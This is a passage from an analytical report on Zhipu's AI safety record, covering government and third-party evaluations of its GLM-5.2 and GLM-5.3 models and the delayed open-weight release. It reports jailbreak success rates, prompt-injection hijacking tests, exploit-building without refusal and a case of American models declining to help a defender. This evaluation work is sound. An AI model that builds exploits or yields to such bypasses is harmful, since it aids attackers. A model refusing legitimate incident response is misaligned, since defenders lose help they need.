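The strongest defence of Chinese companies is that government rules already cover part of what a safety framework would. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that Chinese companies relied less on self-governance than British and American ones because China already had rules on advanced AI, while Britain and the United States had not passed comparable rules for frontier AI. In December its reviewers also gave credit for China's voluntary technical standards on managing risk. A company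 that has to satisfy a regulator before launching a product might see little point in publishing its own rules as well.

The strength of this argument depends on what the rules cover. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that finds unlawful content to remove it promptly, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. These duties are more enforceable than anything in the Seoul commitments, but they apply after the model has produced the content and mainly concern its output to users. A safety framework is supposed to set out in advance what the developer will do if tests show that the model could help with a biological attack.

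The Future of Life Institute found no binding Chinese rules, national or local, on risk treatment, meaning the safeguards a company applies once it has identified a danger. It did cite a voluntary standard under which companies plan their responses, assign responsibilities and monitor the results. It also cited the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guidance document that suggests strict control and full traceability to keep advanced AI from contributing to large-scale lethal weapons. Zhipu could use both in writing its own framework, but neither requires it to write one.

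Officials may examine such risks privately when a company files for permission to launch a service, so the public rules may understate what the government does. But a confidential assessment in Beijing does little for people elsewhere who might face an attack planned with a downloaded model. They cannot know what the officials tested or what level of risk the officials accepted.

In 2026 the institute's reviewers went further, arguing that leaving the matter entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for preventing extreme risks. They said Zhipu should do more research of its own. The criticism is persuasive because the developer sees a new model's abilities first and decides whether to continue training, so a regulator that waits for the company to report problems depends on the company to look for them.

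In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute had listed Zhipu's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency among its signs of progress. That praise is consistent with the reviewers' criticism of passivity, since a company can obey an order to withdraw a model and still do its own testing beforehand. The reviewers made the same criticism of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which suggests that it reflects how Chinese developers relate to their government more than how Zhipu responded to the US government.

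## What model tests and the GLM-5.3 release show

Outside testers found in 2026 that Zhipu's models had weaker safeguards than leading American models, but in some respects stronger ones than two unlisted Chinese rivals. In August 2026, Zhipu held back the weights of a new model, GLM-5.3, for about two weeks because of its hacking ability. It then released them without publishing a risk threshold. Researchers at Anthropic got past the model's safeguards in at least 64% of their attempts. The delay is the clearest case of Zhipu changing a release for safety reasons, but it is weak evidence about the Entity List because the jump in the model's abilities is enough to explain the delay.

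### CAICT's test of coding models

CAICT, which runs the Chinese commitments, tested 15 open-source models that write computer code. Two came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI. CAICT released its ratings in July 2025, six months after Zhipu was added to the Entity List, and the full results that November.

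The testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as help with writing malicious software. They rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that non-experts who described what they wanted got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. It also reports that the models turned down fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get round their refusals, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious ends.

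CAICT gave the same tasks to models from one listed company, Zhipu, and two unlisted ones. This could have allowed an ideal comparison, but CAICT anonymised most of the results. Zhipu's four models could be the four with the lowest risk ratings, or include both of the high-risk ones. The overall percentages are also a poor guide to Zhipu's models, because more than half of the models tested were Alibaba's.

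CAICT opened a new round in 2026, with tests in June and July, and said it would issue certificates and publicise the results. Companies register voluntarily, so the published results may over-represent those that expect to do well.

### The US government's test of GLM-5.2

CAISI tested both what GLM-5.2 could do and what it would refuse to do. CAISI's main measure of hacking ability was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it. It then has to build the most powerful exploit (code that uses the flaw to attack) it can. The score is the share of 16 possible steps towards full control that the model achieves across all the flaws.

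GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. To combine this with other tests, CAISI used a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates an ability θ for each AI model and a difficulty δ for each task:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, an AI model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points better would succeed at the same task about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2's hacking ability on this scale was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and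 DeepSeek V4-Pro match closed models released four to seven months before them.

The safeguard results were mixed:

| What CAISI tested | Method | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 requests with a stated harmful purpose, with and without public jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
| Building exploits | 10 ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
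| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, scored for compliance and detail | Answered more often than the American models, less often than the other Chinese ones |
| Hijacking by hidden instructions | 31 public attacks planted in emails, calendar entries and documents | Never hijacked by these attacks |

The first two results differ because GLM-5.2 reacted more to a stated bad purpose than to the task itself. It would refuse a user who announced a plan to attack a company but would build an exploit for one who gave no reason. This leaves a large gap, since attackers don't have to state their purpose.

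CAISI's comparison partly reflects how people get access to the models, because it tested the American models with their developers' extra filters and the Chinese ones without any, as someone who downloaded the weights would use them. This fairly measures what an attacker can obtain, but Zhipu's own online service may block more. The biology test also did not check whether answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer counted against a model. On the other hand, CAISI did not remove the models' trained refusals, as an attacker could.

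CAISI belongs to the department that listed Zhipu, which is a reason to look for bias, but several of its findings favour the company. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is on the Entity List. If losing access to American technology had badly damaged Zhipu's safety work, its model would probably have done worse than theirs. The results are some evidence against the lost-resources hypothesis, although Zhipu may have been ahead of both companies before it was listed.

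Zhipu itself reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

### SaferAI's test

SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, was more critical. It found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or its dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications.

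SaferAI's result fits well with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit. It seems to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, but the difference is probably due to the choice of tasks. CAISI's 30 requests stated a harmful purpose, whereas a dual-use task could come from an honest scientist.

A complete lack of refusals is a bad sign in a model that anyone can download, but stricter refusals can block the people responding to an attack as well as the attackers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its own systems after American models declined to help.

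### How Zhipu released GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. It built both from the same base model, so all of the improvement came from post-training. *GLM-5.3*, the model card that Zhipu published with the weights, describes hacking ability as developing "faster than we expected". The table compares Zhipu's reported results with those of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.

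| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for browser flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Attack-building tasks completed, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | The same | 39 | 130 | 247 |

CAISI's figure of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is close to Zhipu's 24.4%, although the two used slightly different scoring. This makes Zhipu's baseline credible.

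The increase was partly deliberate. According to Axios, Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the model also improved more than expected at exploiting flaws. The two skills are closely related, since confirming that a flaw is real involves part of the work of attacking it.

Zhipu said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Selected launch partners would get access first, and only verified users could use the most sensitive hacking functions, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

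Zhipu did not name the partners. An online copy of its application form, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, invites organisations working in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology to apply. If American or European security firms took part, that would be evidence against the idea that foreign partners avoid a company on the Entity List. If all the partners were Chinese, that would be only weak evidence for the idea, because Zhipu might have preferred companies it knew.

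Zhipu announced the release of GLM-5.3's weights on the evening of 28 August and said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology firm, dates the files to 25 August. Zhipu may have uploaded them before announcing them. If people could download them on the 25th, the wait lasted 11 days.

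By 2 September, users had downloaded the full model more than 94,000 times, and others had posted compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware.

### What the tests of GLM-5.3 found

Zhipu's model card includes pages of detail on how the company measured GLM-5.3's abilities, including the number of tasks, the time limits and the steps taken to prevent cheating. The card has no results from the two weeks of safety evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell what the evaluators tried, what they found or what Zhipu changed.

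Zhipu told Reuters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring normally run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, and can remove them. The plan to restrict the most sensitive functions to verified users has the same weakness. The downloadable model's card gives the same ExploitBench score that Zhipu announced before releasing the weights, so the public version presumably has the same abilities. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model.

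The best evidence on the remaining safeguards comes from Anthropic, a competitor. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found a month after the release that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on.

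Anthropic competes with Zhipu and restricts access to its own most capable hacking models, so it has an interest in portraying open release as reckless. Still, its findings are plausible. CAISI had already seen GLM-5.2 build exploits without refusing, and Fasano and colleagues report that in September it rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. They also accept that defenders can benefit from the model.

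American and British government tests of Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model a month before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, suggested that the danger from open models was modest. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, for any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws with their safeguards off. This result does not carry over to GLM-5.3, which scored far above Kimi K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench in Zhipu's comparison.

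### A costly safety measure or a short commercial delay

Developers of open models often publish the weights on the first day. Zhipu did not, and arguably accepted a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety. Open weights are central to its appeal, and its competitor Moonshot already offered the equally capable Kimi K3 for download. Zhipu also drew attention to the danger of its own product, when it could have described the ExploitBench score purely as an achievement.

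However, the delay also benefited Zhipu commercially. Other companies could not host GLM-5.3 until the weights came out, so for two weeks anyone who wanted the model had to buy it from Zhipu, through a subscription or its paid service for software developers. The partner programme could also attract security firms as customers. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Zhipu launched the model alongside a public record of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Hacking ability was part of the sales pitch, and a safety delay is good publicity because it suggests that the model is powerful.

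KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that Zhipu's share price fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement. The fall is poor evidence that the delay was costly, because the shares had risen more than 2,000% between January and late June and investors had other worries, including the cost of running the models.

Chinese companies had already delayed publishing the weights of models they had announced. In early April 2026 Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba were all holding back weights that they said needed more work, according to AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026). The August delay differed in that Zhipu gave safety as the reason and set a date.

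Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a standard licence with almost no conditions. GLM-5.3's licence adds a security review for companies that sell access to the model and have revenue above $10 billion a year. Zhipu decides what the review involves. The requirement covers the largest cloud providers, which tend to have good security already, but exempts small companies and criminal groups. It makes more sense as a way for Zhipu to bargain with large competitors than as protection against hackers.

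Zhipu also published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back the main model. This may have undermined the delay, depending on how good Flash is at hacking.

The delay looks like a real precaution that required little sacrifice from Zhipu. It gave the company some time to find problems and gave defenders some warning. OpenAI and Anthropic went further by requiring organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and they set no end date for this restriction. Zhipu lifted its restriction on the weights after two weeks, although the model was still just as dangerous if misused.

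### The missing threshold

Zhipu had not published the risk threshold that the Seoul commitments call for, so nobody outside the company could tell what test result would have kept the weights private. It also announced an approximate release date before the safety evaluation was complete. A developer can still miss a target date, but it is hard to promise a date if the evaluation could stop the release.

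Zhipu could have published a rule in 2025 against releasing the weights of any model that scored above 50% on ExploitBench with its refusals removed, unless it found a safeguard that downloaders could not disable. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, so Zhipu would have had to keep the weights private, find such a safeguard, or publicly explain why it was changing its rule. Outsiders would have learned more about Zhipu's priorities from any of these than they did from a two-week delay. The 50% figure is only an illustration, and a serious threshold would rest on an analysis of how much harm an attacker could do.

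Zhipu now claims that GLM-5.3 scores higher on CyberGym than Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. This also makes it harder for the company to argue, at least for hacking, that its models are too far behind the frontier for the Seoul commitments to apply.

### Why the tests cannot isolate the effect of the listing

CAISI and SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 about a year and a half after the United States listed Zhipu, and neither test included an earlier Zhipu model as a baseline. The results therefore show how the model behaved when it was tested, but not whether the listing changed Zhipu's safeguards. Weak refusals in 2026 could result from lost resources, or from a decision Zhipu would have made anyway to please programmers who dislike refusals. Strong refusals would also have had more than one possible explanation.

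The GLM-5.3 delay is similarly hard to attribute to the Entity List, because several other things could have prompted it. The most obvious is the model's hacking ability, which had more than doubled on ExploitBench in two months. Anthropic had set an example in April by restricting a model for the same reason, and Zhipu's announcement used similar language. The US government was also considering rules for open models, according to Axios, which gave Zhipu a reason to look responsible regardless of the Entity List.

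In July, Xi Jinping warned publicly about loss of control over AI, apparently for the first time, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Loss of control is a different danger from hackers misusing a model, but a company might still respond to his warning. Chinese officials do not seem to have objected to open weights as such. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* infers from the release of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not regard the risk as unacceptable.

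In the earlier illustration, a company seeking a better reputation was six times as likely to delay a release by a month for foreign evaluators as a company unaffected by its listing. Zhipu's delay is weaker evidence because it was half as long, Zhipu's partners are unknown, and the delay may have helped sales. If the probability of such a delay were 50% for a company seeking a better reputation and 30% for an unaffected one, the delay would raise the chance that Zhipu was seeking a better reputation from 50% to about 63%.

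Researchers could run a better test because open weights remain available. They could download models that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba published before January 2025 and give them the same requests as the companies' newer models. They could then compare the changes in refusal rates using difference-in-differences, as Albertson and colleagues did for revenue.

If Zhipu's refusals of dangerous requests had risen from 40% to 60%, for example, and its rivals' from 40% to 55%, the estimated improvement would be five percentage points. With only one newly listed developer, a gap that small could easily come from an unrelated change in how Zhipu trained its models. A gap of 30 points would be harder to dismiss, but researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as Zhipu's share sale and its growing number of foreign users.
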